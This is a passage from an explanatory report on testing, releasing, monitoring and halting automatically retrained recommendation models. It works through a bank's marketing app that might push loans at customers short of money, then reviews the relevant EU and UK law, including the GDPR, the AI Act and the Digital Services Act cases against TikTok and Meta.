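A model that fails a guardrail measure should not be released. *AutoLR* (Zhang, Chen and Xiao, 2026) describes such a rule at the Chinese company NetEase, where software develops and tests new recommendation models for a gaming app. The software rejects a candidate if any protected measure falls by more than a set amount, however good its main score is. Spotify applied a similar condition in a live test that counted how many recommendations each user saw, requiring that the time users spent on recommended content not fall, according to *Incremental Recommendation via Causal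 Models* (2026).

The bank should require evidence that any rise in missed payments is smaller than a stated limit. If it requires only that a test show no statistically significant rise, a small test will nearly always pass, because it has too little data to reliably detect one.

Exploration traffic can also show whether choosing messages by a proxy such as clicks leads to worse later outcomes. *When Offline Evaluation Misleads* (Lee, Dash and colleagues, 2026) recommends ranking the messages by average proxy result and again by average later outcome, then comparing the rankings. In a simulation, people with better proxy results also tended to have better outcomes, with a correlation of 0.77. But the messages with the best average proxy results had the worst average outcomes, and a model that maximised the proxy did 50% worse than random choice. On push notifications at Thumbtack, the online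 marketplace where the researchers work, the correlation between the two rankings was −0.80, though with only five messages this could easily be chance.

#### Running a model unseen

When the bank runs the new model unseen, the model receives live data and records which message it would choose, while customers still see the old model's choices. Customers can't react to the new choices, but the bank can count them immediately. Suppose the old model shows the loan message to 20% of customers who are short of money, and the new one would show it to 60%. The bank can see this difference on the first day, for all 100,000 of these customers, without waiting for anyone to borrow or miss a payment. This inexpensive check may be the most useful one for the bank's most serious risk.

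#### Canary, full release and rollback

A canary release gives the new model to a small share of customers, but both models usually learn from the same log, and customers on the old model produce most of it. A small live test therefore doesn't reproduce the conditions of a full release and often favours the old model, according to *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* (2025). *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) cites a field experiment that found bias from shared data on a full-scale recommendation system.

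Shared data could also hide a harmful feedback loop at the bank. With a 5% canary, 95% of the next model's training data comes from the old model's choices, so the new model has little influence on its successor until full release. To study that influence earlier, the bank would have to retrain the canary model only on the canary's own data, which is a twentieth of the usual amount.

Releasing a new model to everyone makes its effect harder to measure, because no one is left on the old model. *COTTI* (2026) describes a shopping recommender that raised the purchase rate by 3.14% in a ten-day test on 25% of traffic. The company released the model to everyone two days after the test. According to the paper, comparisons with earlier periods may reflect prices or advertising campaigns rather than the model. The paper also states that it doesn't report how the test divided the traffic, so readers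 can't check whether the groups were comparable. The bank can keep a small group of customers on the old model to preserve a fair comparison.

The bank needs a quick way to return to the previous model if a release goes wrong. SE-ML recommends an automatic rollback path for models that underperform. The bank therefore has to keep the previous model in working order, along with the software that prepares its inputs. It should also mark the rows that the withdrawn model produced. If those rows stay in the training data unmarked and unweighted, the next retraining can repeat the same mistake.

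### Why the previous model isn't a sufficient reference

Suppose the bank approves any model whose click rate is at most 1% worse than its predecessor's. After twenty releases, the click rate can be as low as:

4.0% × 0.99²⁰ = 3.3%

The latest model is 18% worse than the first, although every release passed. The same happens with a guardrail. If each new model may raise missed payments by 1% of the current rate, that rate can rise from 1.0% to 1.2% over successive releases.

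The bank can't solve this by banning small losses, because a live test would need about 3.8 million displays per model to detect a fall of 1%. Detecting the total fall of 18% takes only about 10,500 displays per model. The bank can therefore detect a slow decline with far less data by comparing new models with a fixed reference, such as the first approved model.

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated this problem for software that diagnoses a disease. Each proposed update made one measure of accuracy slightly worse and improved another by half as much. The first model correctly identified 79% of sick people and 79% of healthy ones. When each update had to pass a comparison with only the latest approved model, both figures fell to about 72%. When it had to pass comparisons with all previously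 approved models, they fell only to 78%.

Comparing updates only with the first model is also not enough. In another simulation, models improved for a while and then alternated between getting worse and getting better. Once they were much better than the first model, a bad update could still easily beat it. A policy that compared updates only with the first model ended at 75% on both measures, while the policy that compared them with all approved models ended at 80%.

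The bank could compare each new model with its predecessor, the first approved model and the best one so far. It should run all of them on the same recent data, because comparing this December's click rate with last June's would confuse seasonal changes with differences between the models. The models' ranking can still change over time. Feng and colleagues found that their method worked poorly when the best model at one time was no longer the best at another. The bank can also use the random choices in its exploration traffic as a baseline, which doesn't become outdated because those choices don't depend on old data. If the model's click rate falls from 1.6 times the random rate to 1.3 times, with the same stock of messages, its choices have probably become worse.

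A reference can also be wrong by chance. At NetEase, a candidate that did well enough in a single test on logged data became the baseline for later candidates. The required improvement was probably around 0.001 on the main score, while the middle half of all candidates' results spanned about 0.0012. The software didn't measure how much a model's score varied between repeated runs, so some candidates may have passed by luck. Zhang and colleagues call this the "KEEP ratchet", because each lucky result stays in place and the record looks like steady progress. They recommend repeating a test before its winner becomes the new baseline.

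### How large a canary needs to be

The size of a canary depends on the smallest change the bank wants to detect. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real change, a common rule of thumb is:

Number per group = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the average of the two rates and d is the difference between them. To detect a fall in the click rate from 4.0% to 3.8%, the bank needs:

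16 × 0.039 × 0.961 / 0.002² = about 150,000 displays per group

A 5% canary contains 50,000 customers and takes three days to reach the number of displays the formula gives. The bank should still run it for at least a week, because customers behave differently at weekends. The canary also needs somewhat more displays than the formula gives, because a customer who ignores a message on Monday will probably ignore it on Tuesday too.

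Missed payments are much harder. Suppose 1.0% of customers who are short of money normally miss a payment in a given period, and the bank wants to detect a rise to 1.2%:

16 × 0.011 × 0.989 / 0.002² = about 44,000 customers per group

The bank would also have to wait 90 days, and a 5% canary would contain only 5,000 customers who are short of money. Even if 1.0% of them missed payments, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1.3%. If the bank compared them with all 95,000 others who are short of money, the smallest rise it could reliably detect would be from 1.0% to about 1.4%. On full release, a rise of that size would mean 400 more people missing payments.

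The canary would have to cover 44% of all customers to include 44,000 who are short of money, which is too large to be much of a precaution. If missed payments rose to 1.2%, 88 people in the canary would miss payments because of the new model.

The early indicator helps somewhat. In the earlier figures, 10% of borrowers went into overdraft within 14 days of taking a loan. Detecting a rise to 20% takes about 200 loans per group. At the earlier rate of 100 loans a day to customers who are short of money, a 5% canary produces five loans a day, so the bank would need 54 days, 40 to make 200 loans and 14 more to see the overdrafts. A 20% canary would take 24 days.

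Passing a canary test is therefore much stronger evidence about clicks than about harm. For the loan message, the bank has to rely mainly on the unseen run and on limits such as the cap of ten new loans a day. It could also release the new model for the other 19 messages first and keep using the old rules to choose who sees the loan message until it has enough evidence.

### Which releases a person should approve

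Having a person approve each release takes staff time and delays the release. At 18 releases a year and four hours per review, the bank would spend only 72 hours a year on reviews. If it had 50 such models and retrained each one weekly, reviews would take 10,400 hours a year, or full-time work for about six people.

The delay caused by review can matter more than the time reviewers spend. In the earlier calculation, a model's daily loss grew by 400 clicks for each day of age. If every release waits two days for approval, customers always see a model that is two days older than it would otherwise be. The bank then loses an extra 800 clicks a day, or 16,000 per release if it releases every 20 days. The expected harm per release was 60,000 clicks. Ignoring the reviewers' time, reviewing every release is worthwhile if reviewers stop more than about 27% of the harmful ones (16,000 / 60,000).

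It is uncertain whether human reviewers would catch bad models, and neither Feng and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues measured how many they do. A reviewer who sees only a higher click rate and passed checks has little reason to reject the model, and she may stop reading closely after a dozen similar reports. Reviews probably work better when they are less frequent and there is a real question to decide.

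At NetEase, software handles everything up to the tests on logged data. Engineers then decide which candidates enter a live test, and a separate review determines which ones go to all users. For two parts of the app, the software completed 1,586 evaluations in several months, while the paper lists nine launch reviews. For medical software, Feng and colleagues suggest letting updates go through automatically under strict statistical rules and having experts carry out a thorough review every couple of years.

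The bank could let software release a model that differs from its predecessor only in having newer training data, provided that every check passes by a clear margin. A person should decide in these cases:

- The bank has changed the measure the model optimises, its inputs or the rules about who may see a message.
- The stock includes a new message about credit or another product that can seriously harm some customers.
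- The unseen run shows a large change in what customers who are short of money would see.
- A guardrail result is close to its limit, or the test was too small to rule out serious harm.
- The gain in clicks is unusually large, which may point to a logging fault or to more lending.
- The bank has recently rolled back a model.

The reviewer needs to see the comparison with the fixed reference, the results for each customer group and the number of people who would see the loan message under each model. She also needs the authority to refuse the release, and a working old model to keep in use if she does.

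## Monitoring the system after release and stopping it

Tests before release last days or weeks, but a feedback loop can take months to change what customers see. The bank therefore has to keep measuring after each release, and someone needs the authority to stop the system.

### How companies monitor models in practice

Companies leave many of their models unmonitored. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024), a survey of practitioners, estimates that companies monitor 39% of the models they have in use. The most common answer was under 20%. *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 91 practitioners, and 77% said they monitored their systems. Both figures may be right, because a team can monitor its most important model and neglect the rest.

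Monitoring doesn't guarantee a quick repair. In the survey of 91 practitioners, about 40% needed between three days and more than a week to find and fix a problem. If a faulty model led the bank to make 100 loans a day to customers who were short of money, the bank would make at least 300 such loans during a repair that took three days or more.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources, including research papers and the websites of monitoring tools. The sources focused more on the model and its input data than on effects on users and the business, and only two covered concept drift. Software usually detected problems and sent alerts, while people set up the monitors and investigated the causes. Of the 78 sources that presented a method or tool, 45 reported no formal evaluation and only nine tested it in live use. The bank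 should therefore test any tool it buys on artificial faults before relying on it.

Two common failures are alarms that people ignore and dashboards that nobody is responsible for. In the review, 15 sources reported trouble with alarm levels, which can lead engineers to silence their alerts, as happened at Meta. Another 30 sources reported unclear responsibilities or missing skills. These counts measure how often authors mention a problem, which may differ from how often it occurs. A survey in *ML-Enabled Systems Model Deployment and Monitoring* (2024) also found that practitioners struggle to choose measures, have little experience with monitoring and often have to build their own tools.

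### A monitoring plan for the bank

To avoid these failures, the plan below assigns a person and an action to every alarm. The holdout group in the third row is a set of customers who stay on an old model for comparison.

| What the bank watches | Measure | How often | Alarm level | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Share of blanks and zeros in each field | Daily | Twice the normal share | Data engineer | Blocks retraining and repairs the data |
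| Predictions | Gap between predicted and actual clicks in each customer group | Daily | Over 5% for three days | Data scientist | Checks the log, then looks for drift |
| Choices: loans | Loan message's share of displays to customers who are short of money | Daily | 5 points above the holdout group | Credit-risk manager | Withdraws the message and starts the stopping procedure |
| Choices: concentration | Effective number of messages | Weekly | Below 10 | Product manager | Finds out which messages are crowding out the rest |
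| Choices: repetition | Share of customers who saw one message more than 15 times in 30 days | Weekly | Over 5% | Product manager | Limits repeats |
| Outcomes: clicks | Seven-day click rate | Daily | Below 3.6% | Data scientist | Runs the data checks and decides on early retraining |
| Outcomes: early signs of harm | Share of borrowers in overdraft within 14 days of the loan | Weekly | Over 15% | Credit-risk manager | Starts the stopping procedure |
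| Outcomes: harm | Missed payments on loans at least 90 days old | Monthly | Over 9% | Credit-risk manager | Starts the stopping procedure and contacts borrowers |
| Retraining | Number and causes of retrainings | At each retraining | Third early retraining in a quarter | Model owner | Pauses retraining until someone has found the cause |

The levels are starting points, and the bank should adjust them to fit its own records. Normally, 10% of borrowers go into overdraft within 14 days. With 700 loans a week, chance typically moves that figure by about one percentage point, so a reading above 15% is very unlikely to be due to chance.

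AWS recommends setting the severity of each alarm according to its effect on the business. The bank might phone someone at night about the loan and overdraft alarms and leave the others until morning. Each person in the table also needs a deputy to respond to alarms when that person is on holiday.

### Signs of a feedback loop

A loop often affects the system's choices before it affects any outcome, so the bank can detect it early by counting what customers see. One useful count is the effective number of messages. If s is a message's share of all displays, then:

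Effective number = 1 / (the sum of s² over all messages)

If 20 messages are used equally, the effective number is 20. Suppose that in January five messages each have 10% of displays and the other 15 share the remaining half equally. The effective number is then 15. By April, the loan and savings messages have 25% each, the insurance message has 20% and the other 17 share the rest equally. The effective number has fallen to 5.9, although all 20 messages are still in use.

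The bank-wide effective number could stay at 15 even if the app showed each customer the same message every day, as long as different customers got different messages. The bank should therefore also count how many different messages each customer sees. Over 30 days, random choice would show a customer about 16 of the 20 messages. A model that always ranked the same message first for her would show her fewer than two on average, even with 2% exploration traffic.

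The bank should also calculate the loan message's share of displays for each group of customers. If the share rises from 10% to 25% overall, it might have risen from 19% to 70% among customers who are short of money and only from 9% to 20% among everyone else.

If the loan message's share goes from 10% to 12%, 15%, 19% and 25% over four releases, the increases grow from 2 points to 3, 4 and 6, which suggests a runaway loop by Hardt's test. A sudden increase in early retraining is another warning sign, especially if the same trigger keeps firing.

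At Roblox, an online gaming platform, a new thumbnail design had no clear effect in tests before launch but improved results afterwards. *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments* suggests that the wider release gave creators a reason to adapt their images and gave the algorithm more data on the items that benefited. The paper recommends checking after a release which items are shown more often, how engagement with them changes, and whether displays have become more concentrated on popular items. A small test could also miss harm that depends on scale.

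### Separating retraining from outside changes

A rise in loan messages may have a cause other than retraining. Customers' balances may have fallen because energy prices went up, and even an unchanged model might then choose the loan message more often. A holdout group can distinguish between the two explanations.

The bank could keep a random 5% of its customers, or 50,000 people, on January's model and never retrain it. *Don't be a Holdout holdout*, a blog post by Statsig, which sells testing software, describes a similar practice at Facebook. Product teams there withheld all new features from 1–5% of users for six months, measured the features' combined effect and then started a new group.

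Suppose the loan message had 10% of displays in both groups in January. By April, it has 25% under the retrained model and 12% in the holdout group, whose frozen model uses the same input fields:

Effect of retraining = (25 − 10) − (12 − 10) = 13 percentage points

About 13 of the 15 points therefore come from retraining. The frozen model's formula hasn't changed, so its 2-point rise must come from changes in the inputs. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) uses the same logic to study anomaly detectors, comparing a fixed detector with others trained on later periods. This separates the effect of adapting a model from the effect of drift.

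The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- The bank assigned customers at random, and outside events affected both groups equally.
- Both groups have the same stock of messages and the same rules about who may see them.
- What one group sees doesn't affect the other group.
- The frozen model's own choices didn't change its customers' inputs. If they did, part of the 2 points is also self-induced.

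The 13 points also combine good and bad effects of retraining. If lower interest rates made loans more attractive, only the retrained model would adjust. The bank can look for such concept drift from outside the system in the frozen model's prediction errors, since customers in the holdout group would click the loan message more often than the frozen model predicts.

For a finer breakdown, the bank can run other models unseen on the same customers' data:

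| Model and customers | Loan message's share | Increase | Likely source of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen model on the holdout group, January | 10% | | |
| Frozen model on the holdout group, April | 12% | 2 | Outside changes in customers' circumstances |
| Frozen model, run unseen on all other customers | 16% | 4 | Changes the retrained models caused, such as lower balances after borrowing |
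| Model retrained only on exploration traffic, run unseen on the same customers | 18% | 2 | Newer data on what people click |
| Retrained model in use | 25% | 7 | Learning from its own choices |

In this example, the system itself caused 11 of the 15 points, 4 through changes in customers and 7 through distorted training data. The split is rough because exploration traffic provides relatively little data and the customers who see random messages have also seen the system's earlier choices.

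### How a holdout group can mislead

With 50,000 customers, the bank can measure the frozen model's choices very precisely. Harm is harder to measure because only about 5,000 of these customers are short of money. As with the 5% canary, the smallest difference in missed payments that the bank could reliably detect over one 90-day period is about 0.4 percentage points. Combining four periods would lower this to about 0.2 points, or somewhat more because the same people tend to miss payments repeatedly.

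#### Contact between the groups

Customers can influence each other. A woman in the holdout group may take out a loan because her husband saw the message, which reduces the measured difference between the groups. Assigning all members of a household to the same group would reduce this problem.

Test groups can also influence each other through shared data. In *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) examined a test on a global recommender system in which an algorithm promoted recent content in some countries. In the comparison countries, people engaged more with this content where their earlier choices had overlapped more with those of people in the test countries. The two algorithms learned from the same data, so the tested algorithm had probably affected the other's recommendations.

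A frozen model doesn't learn, but the retrained model can still affect its choices through shared input data. Suppose one input is each message's click rate across the whole bank last week. When the retrained model raises clicks on the loan message, the frozen model receives a higher figure and chooses the message more often. If this raised the holdout's loan share from 12% to 16%, the bank would attribute only 9 points to retraining instead of 13. The bank should calculate such inputs for the holdout group from that group's data alone, and leave the holdout's rows out of the retrained model's training data.

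The problem is greater if the bank compares two models that both keep learning. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) shows formally that a model trained on pooled data differs from one trained on either group's data alone. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* proves that the comparison can even favour the worse algorithm when that algorithm explores too little, because it benefits from the other's exploration without bearing the losses that exploring causes. As a check, the paper suggests giving the apparent winner more traffic in steps. If overall results get worse, the comparison was probably wrong.

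Separate training data would prevent this, but models usually perform worse with less data, and the effect is greater for the smaller group. As a partial solution, Brennan and colleagues mention comparing two groups of equal size and leaving all other customers out of the comparison.

#### Time and customers who leave

After a year, a frozen model has no data on new products and may choose badly for reasons unrelated to the feedback loop. The bank would then overestimate the benefit of retraining. But if the bank replaces the frozen model too soon, it can miss effects that develop slowly.

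*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most thought that the effects of a product change rarely switch direction over time. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, for example, the launch decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. But the participants named changes to content quality as an exception. Facebook gave some users a feed with fewer protections against low-quality content such as clickbait. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered and increased after three months.

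This evidence is mostly about single product changes. Sigerson and colleagues also note that companies usually stop clearly bad tests early, so few of those become long-term tests. When a system retrains every few weeks, the gap between the groups measures the combined effect of all releases, not which release caused it.

The bank could start a new 5% holdout every six months and keep each for a year. It would then always have one fairly recent frozen model and one that had run long enough to reveal slower harm. The two holdouts together would include 10% of customers.

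The bank must also keep counting customers who leave, since their departure can raise the click rate. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) shows in a mathematical model that a short test can give contradictory signals, because it ends before the new algorithm has changed who uses the system. To compare the groups fairly, the bank should follow everyone it originally assigned to each one.

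### Whether it is fair to keep some customers on an older model

The bank withholds an improvement from the holdout group if the retrained model is better, and exposes the other 95% to harm if it is worse. The bank doesn't know in advance which group will be better off, and this uncertainty is the main justification for assigning people at random.

Spotify's *What is a Holdback?* says that companies should weigh the value of a long-term estimate against the engineering work and the disadvantage to users who go without a feature. If the frozen model earned a click rate of 3.7% instead of 4.0%, the bank would lose only 150 of its 40,000 daily clicks. But clicks don't show whether someone missed a message that would have helped them.

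Facebook's test withheld protections that other users had, which the bank shouldn't do. Limits on repetition, the ban on loan messages to people behind on payments, and repairs of known faults should apply to both groups. The bank should also decide in advance what difference in missed payments would end the comparison, so that nobody keeps a harmful model running to get a clearer result.

### What to log

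When a customer asks why she saw a loan message in May, or an investigator suspects one release, the bank has to reconstruct a past choice. It needs these records:

| When | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At each display | Time, customer code and model version | 14 May, 7:02, customer 48213, model 31 |
| At each display | Inputs exactly as the model received them | Balance 212, salary due in nine days |
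| At each display | Messages that the rules excluded | None |
| At each display | Message, propensity and whether the choice was random | Loan, 98.1%, not random |
| At each retraining | Trigger event | Seven-day click rate of 3.5% on 2 May |
| At each retraining | Data version, including dates and excluded rows | 1–30 April, without the holdout group |
| At each retraining | Versions of the code and settings | Code 8.2, settings 14 |
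| At each release | Test results and approval | All checks passed; approved by the model owner |

The model version links each display to the records of its retraining and release, so the bank doesn't have to copy those records into a million rows a day. If software approved the release, the log should record the rule the software applied.

Glerean's *Continuous validation, re-evaluation, decommissioning* stresses that staff must be able to find out what changed in an automatically retrained model and how it did in tests. The bank can check this each quarter by running the stored model on the stored inputs for 1,000 past choices and comparing the results with the original choices. If the model picks a different message for a choice that wasn't random, something is missing from the log.

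### Why retraining is the wrong first response to harm

In the survey of 91 practitioners, respondents named retraining as a remedy for drift and poor performance. Retraining can work well when a model is merely out of date, but if the model's own choices are causing harm, it can make that harm permanent.

Suppose the overdraft alarm goes off while 70% of the messages shown to customers who are short of money are loan messages. The last 20 days of the log then contain 1.4 million displays of the loan message to this group and perhaps only 2,000 random displays of the savings message. A new model trained on this log without correction would learn mainly from clicks on messages that the suspect model chose, and would probably rank the loan message first again.

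Retraining can also stop drift alarms, because many drift detectors compare current data with the model's training data. If the bank trains a new model on data in which loan messages make up 25% of displays, the detector will treat 25% as normal. The bank should therefore compare harm with a baseline that it doesn't reset at each retraining.

### How to stop the system and restart it

Finding the cause of a fault is often slow. It was the most common difficulty in Naveed and colleagues' review, with mentions in 31 of the 94 sources. The bank should therefore limit the harm first and look for the cause afterwards:

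1. Stop automatic retraining and release. The person on duty should be able to do this without asking for approval.
2. Return to a trusted model or a fixed rule. The previous version may not be safe, because in the earlier example it already gave the loan message 19% of displays. The bank could return to January's model, or show each customer the other 19 messages in turn. Staff also have to check whether emails or call-centre lists use the suspect model's predictions.
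3. Preserve the evidence. Suspend automatic deletion and save copies of the model, its training data, the settings and the logs before anyone repairs them.
4. Find the affected customers and help them, for example by offering easier repayment terms.
5. Repair the data. Mark the rows that the suspect models produced, then exclude them or correct them with propensities. Also record which borrowers received help, because it will affect whether they repay.
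6. Restart under limits. Test the new model on a small group, have a person approve each release and apply the cap of ten new loans a day to customers who are short of money.

A pause loses few clicks compared with the serious harm it could prevent. Delaying a retraining from day 20 to day 30 loses the bank about 80,000 extra clicks, while it earlier valued the harm from a bad release at 3,000,000 clicks. If the pause would prevent all of that harm, it is worthwhile when the alarm has more than about a 3% chance of being genuine. Even a fixed rule with a click rate of 2.5% would lose only 450,000 clicks in 30 days.

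The holdout group helps the bank estimate how many people it has harmed. Suppose that over 80 days, customers who were short of money took 32 loans per 1,000 people in the holdout group and 80 per 1,000 outside it. The 95,000 such customers outside the holdout took 7,600 loans. They would probably have taken about 3,000 of these anyway, so retraining caused about 4,600.

The bank can't tell exactly which loans those were. It can run the trusted model on the stored inputs and first contact the borrowers to whom that model wouldn't have shown the loan message, but it should offer help to all 7,600. If the loan message's share starts to diverge again from its share in the holdout group after the restart, the bank should return to the fixed rule and reconsider what the model optimises, because repairing the data evidently didn't remove the cause.

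## What laws and supervisors require

None of the main rules in the EU, the UK or the US forbids a company to retrain and release a model automatically. What a company must do depends mostly on who it is and what its system is for:

| Rules | Whom they bind | Do they reach an ordinary marketing system? |
|---|---|---|
| EU and UK data protection law | Anyone who uses data about identifiable people | Yes |
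| EU consumer law on unfair practices | Businesses that deal with consumers | Yes |
| AI Act, banned practices | Anyone who supplies or uses AI in the EU | Only if it manipulates people or exploits their weaknesses and is likely to cause significant harm |
| AI Act, high-risk duties | Suppliers and users of AI for listed purposes | Usually not |
| Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small ones | Not if the company shows only its own content |
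| Digital Services Act, Articles 34, 35 and 38 | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU | No |
| UK Consumer Duty | Financial firms with retail customers | Yes, at those firms |
| UK guidance on bank models | Banks that use their own approved models to calculate capital | Yes, at those banks |
| US guidance on bank models | Nobody strictly, but it addresses banks with over $30 billion in assets | Yes, at those banks, as advice |

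A clothes shop whose website picks offers for each visitor has to follow data protection and consumer law, but the other rules in the table usually don't apply to it. A bank faces more rules because it lends money and has financial supervisors.

### Data protection and the right to object

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates personal characteristics, such as economic situation, interests or behaviour. Under this definition, predicting a customer's clicks from her balance and earlier clicks is profiling.

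A company can often use personal data for marketing without consent if it has a legitimate interest that its customers' interests don't outweigh. But under Article 21 of the GDPR, a customer can object to direct marketing at any time without giving a reason. The company must then stop using her data for direct marketing, including any related profiling. UK law gives customers the same right.

If a customer objects to the use of her data for marketing, the bank has to stop showing her marketing messages in its app, including those selected at random for exploration, which are still advertisements. If the system retrains, the bank also has to leave her rows out of the data for the next marketing model. It is less clear whether the bank has to withdraw a model that it has already trained on her data. That may depend on whether anyone could recover her data from the model. The bank can still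 send her payment reminders and fraud warnings, which aren't marketing.

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Choosing an advertisement doesn't normally have such an effect, but guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018 describe an exception. Someone in financial difficulty who regularly sees advertisements for high-interest loans may accept one and fall further into debt.

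Retraining could move the bank's system towards this exception without anyone deciding to do so. In the earlier example, the loan message rose from 19% to 70% of displays to customers who were short of money between January and April. The bank's lawyers might reasonably have treated the system as ordinary advertising in January, but by April their assessment would be out of date. The bank should repeat its legal assessment when the system's choices change, not only when engineers change the software.

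The UK relaxed its version of Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Companies now have more freedom to let software make decisions on its own, unless those decisions rely on sensitive data such as health records. Companies still have to tell people about automated decisions, let them challenge the result, and have a person review it on request.

### When choosing content is high-risk under the AI Act

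The EU's AI Act reserves most of its duties for "high-risk" systems. One of its annexes, Annex III, lists the uses that count as high-risk. Marketing isn't on the list, but some other kinds of content selection are:

| What the system does | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Chooses which savings or insurance message a customer sees | No |
| Chooses which job advertisements a person sees | Yes |
| Marks a student's work at a school and uses the result to choose her next exercises | Yes |
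| Chooses political messages in order to influence how people vote | Yes |
| Estimates whether a customer can repay a loan | Yes, unless its purpose is to detect fraud |

In 2023 the European Parliament also wanted to list the recommender systems of the largest social media platforms, but the final Act left them out.

The rule in the last row of the table gives the bank a reason not to check whether customers can repay before it shows them a loan message. If the bank chooses the message by predicted clicks alone, its system stays off the high-risk list. If it adds a model that estimates each customer's ability to repay, to protect those who can't, that model probably counts as high-risk. But the bank can't avoid the category entirely, because any model that later assesses loan applicants' ability to repay is also high-risk.

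The AI Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet. The 2026 Omnibus, which amended the Act, moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks under other EU laws, such as medical devices.

#### Duties on systems that keep learning

Article 15(4) covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Developers must "eliminate or reduce as far as possible" the risk that biased outputs influence the system's later inputs, and must take suitable measures against any loop that remains.

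A model that decides who gets a loan is one possible example. The lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them. If the model wrongly rejects young applicants, the next training data will contain few young borrowers and can't correct the mistake. The lender could approve a small random share of borderline applications or give extra weight in training to the few young borrowers it has. The Act lets the developer choose the method.

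The Act doesn't define exactly when a system "continues to learn". Its introductory text refers to systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. A system that retrains and releases models without human approval seems to fit this description. It is less clear whether a system fits if staff test and release each version by hand.

Article 72 requires the supplier of a high-risk system to monitor it for as long as it is in use. The supplier must write a monitoring plan, then collect and analyse data on the system's performance. For a loan model, the plan would have to cover data on missed payments, because the model's performance is hard to judge without it.

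Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act determines when a retrained model needs a new legal assessment. Before a high-risk system goes into use, its supplier must have it assessed against the Act's requirements. Suppliers of loan models do this assessment themselves. They must repeat it after a "substantial modification", but changes to a learning system don't count as substantial if the supplier specified them in advance, as part of the first assessment.

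Suppose a lender specifies that it will retrain its loan model every month on the last 24 months of data, with the same inputs. It also specifies that missed payments will stay below 3% of loans, overall and in each age group. A retrained model that stays within these limits needs no new assessment. If the lender adds data from customers' phones, or missed payments reach 4%, the exemption does not cover the change.

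The lender should state such limits as fixed figures. A limit set relative to the previous model would let performance decline slowly over many releases, as in the earlier example of the bank's click rate.

#### Banned practices

Article 5 of the Act could already apply to the bank's marketing. Since February 2025, it has banned AI systems that exploit people's vulnerability due to their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The ban applies if the system seriously distorts their behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

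The ban covers systems that have this effect as well as systems designed to have it. If retraining had led the bank's model to push loans at people in desperate need of cash, the bank couldn't defend itself merely by saying that nobody intended it. But the legal test is demanding. Ordinary advertising that complies with other laws doesn't normally meet it, and a higher click rate among customers who are short of money wouldn't prove exploitation. An authority would need evidence about the message, its effect on what customers did and the resulting harm.

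### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) covers recommender systems on online platforms, which store content for their users and show it to the public. The bank's app isn't such a platform because it shows only the bank's own messages. Even if it were one, its 1,000,000 customers would be far too few for the strictest duties to apply.

Article 27 requires platforms to explain in plain language which factors matter most in their recommendations and why. If users can choose between several versions of a feed, the platform has to make it easy to switch. Small companies are exempt.

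Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must do more. Under Article 34, they must assess at least once a year whether their services create "systemic risks", which include serious harm to users' physical or mental well-being. They must also consider how the design of their recommender systems contributes to these risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks through reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which can include testing and changing their recommender systems.

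Under Article 38, these services must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that works without profiling. This choice alone protects few people. An unnamed official of the European Commission, which enforces these rules, told Politico that only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose the version without personalisation, according to Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026).

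### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission issued several preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta. A preliminary finding is a formal accusation to which the company can reply. It isn't a final decision, and the Commission can't fine a company on the strength of it alone. Three of the findings deal with recommender systems:

| Date | Service | Main objection | What the Commission wants from the recommender system |
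|---|---|---|---|
| 6 February | TikTok | Addictive design | An adapted system |
| 10 July | Facebook and Instagram | Addictive design | A "less engagement-oriented" system |
| 6 November | TikTok | Harmful loops in the "For You" feed | More weight for what users say they want, and none for viewing time |

In February, the European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok covered infinite scrolling, autoplay and push notifications as well as the recommender system, according to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission argued that TikTok had ignored important signs of compulsive use, such as how often people open the app and how long minors use it at night. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", Stokel-Walker reports in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (2026).

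In July, the European Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) adds that users can easily dismiss Meta's tools for limiting their time on the apps. The Commission was then still investigating separately whether Meta's recommender systems draw users into "rabbit holes", or ever narrower streams of content.

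#### What the Commission alleges about TikTok's loop

The November finding concerns rabbit holes on TikTok. Officials said it was the first time EU regulators had directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommender system, and that, to their knowledge, no regulator elsewhere had done so (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). However, the two earlier findings also criticised recommender systems, but not as their main subject.

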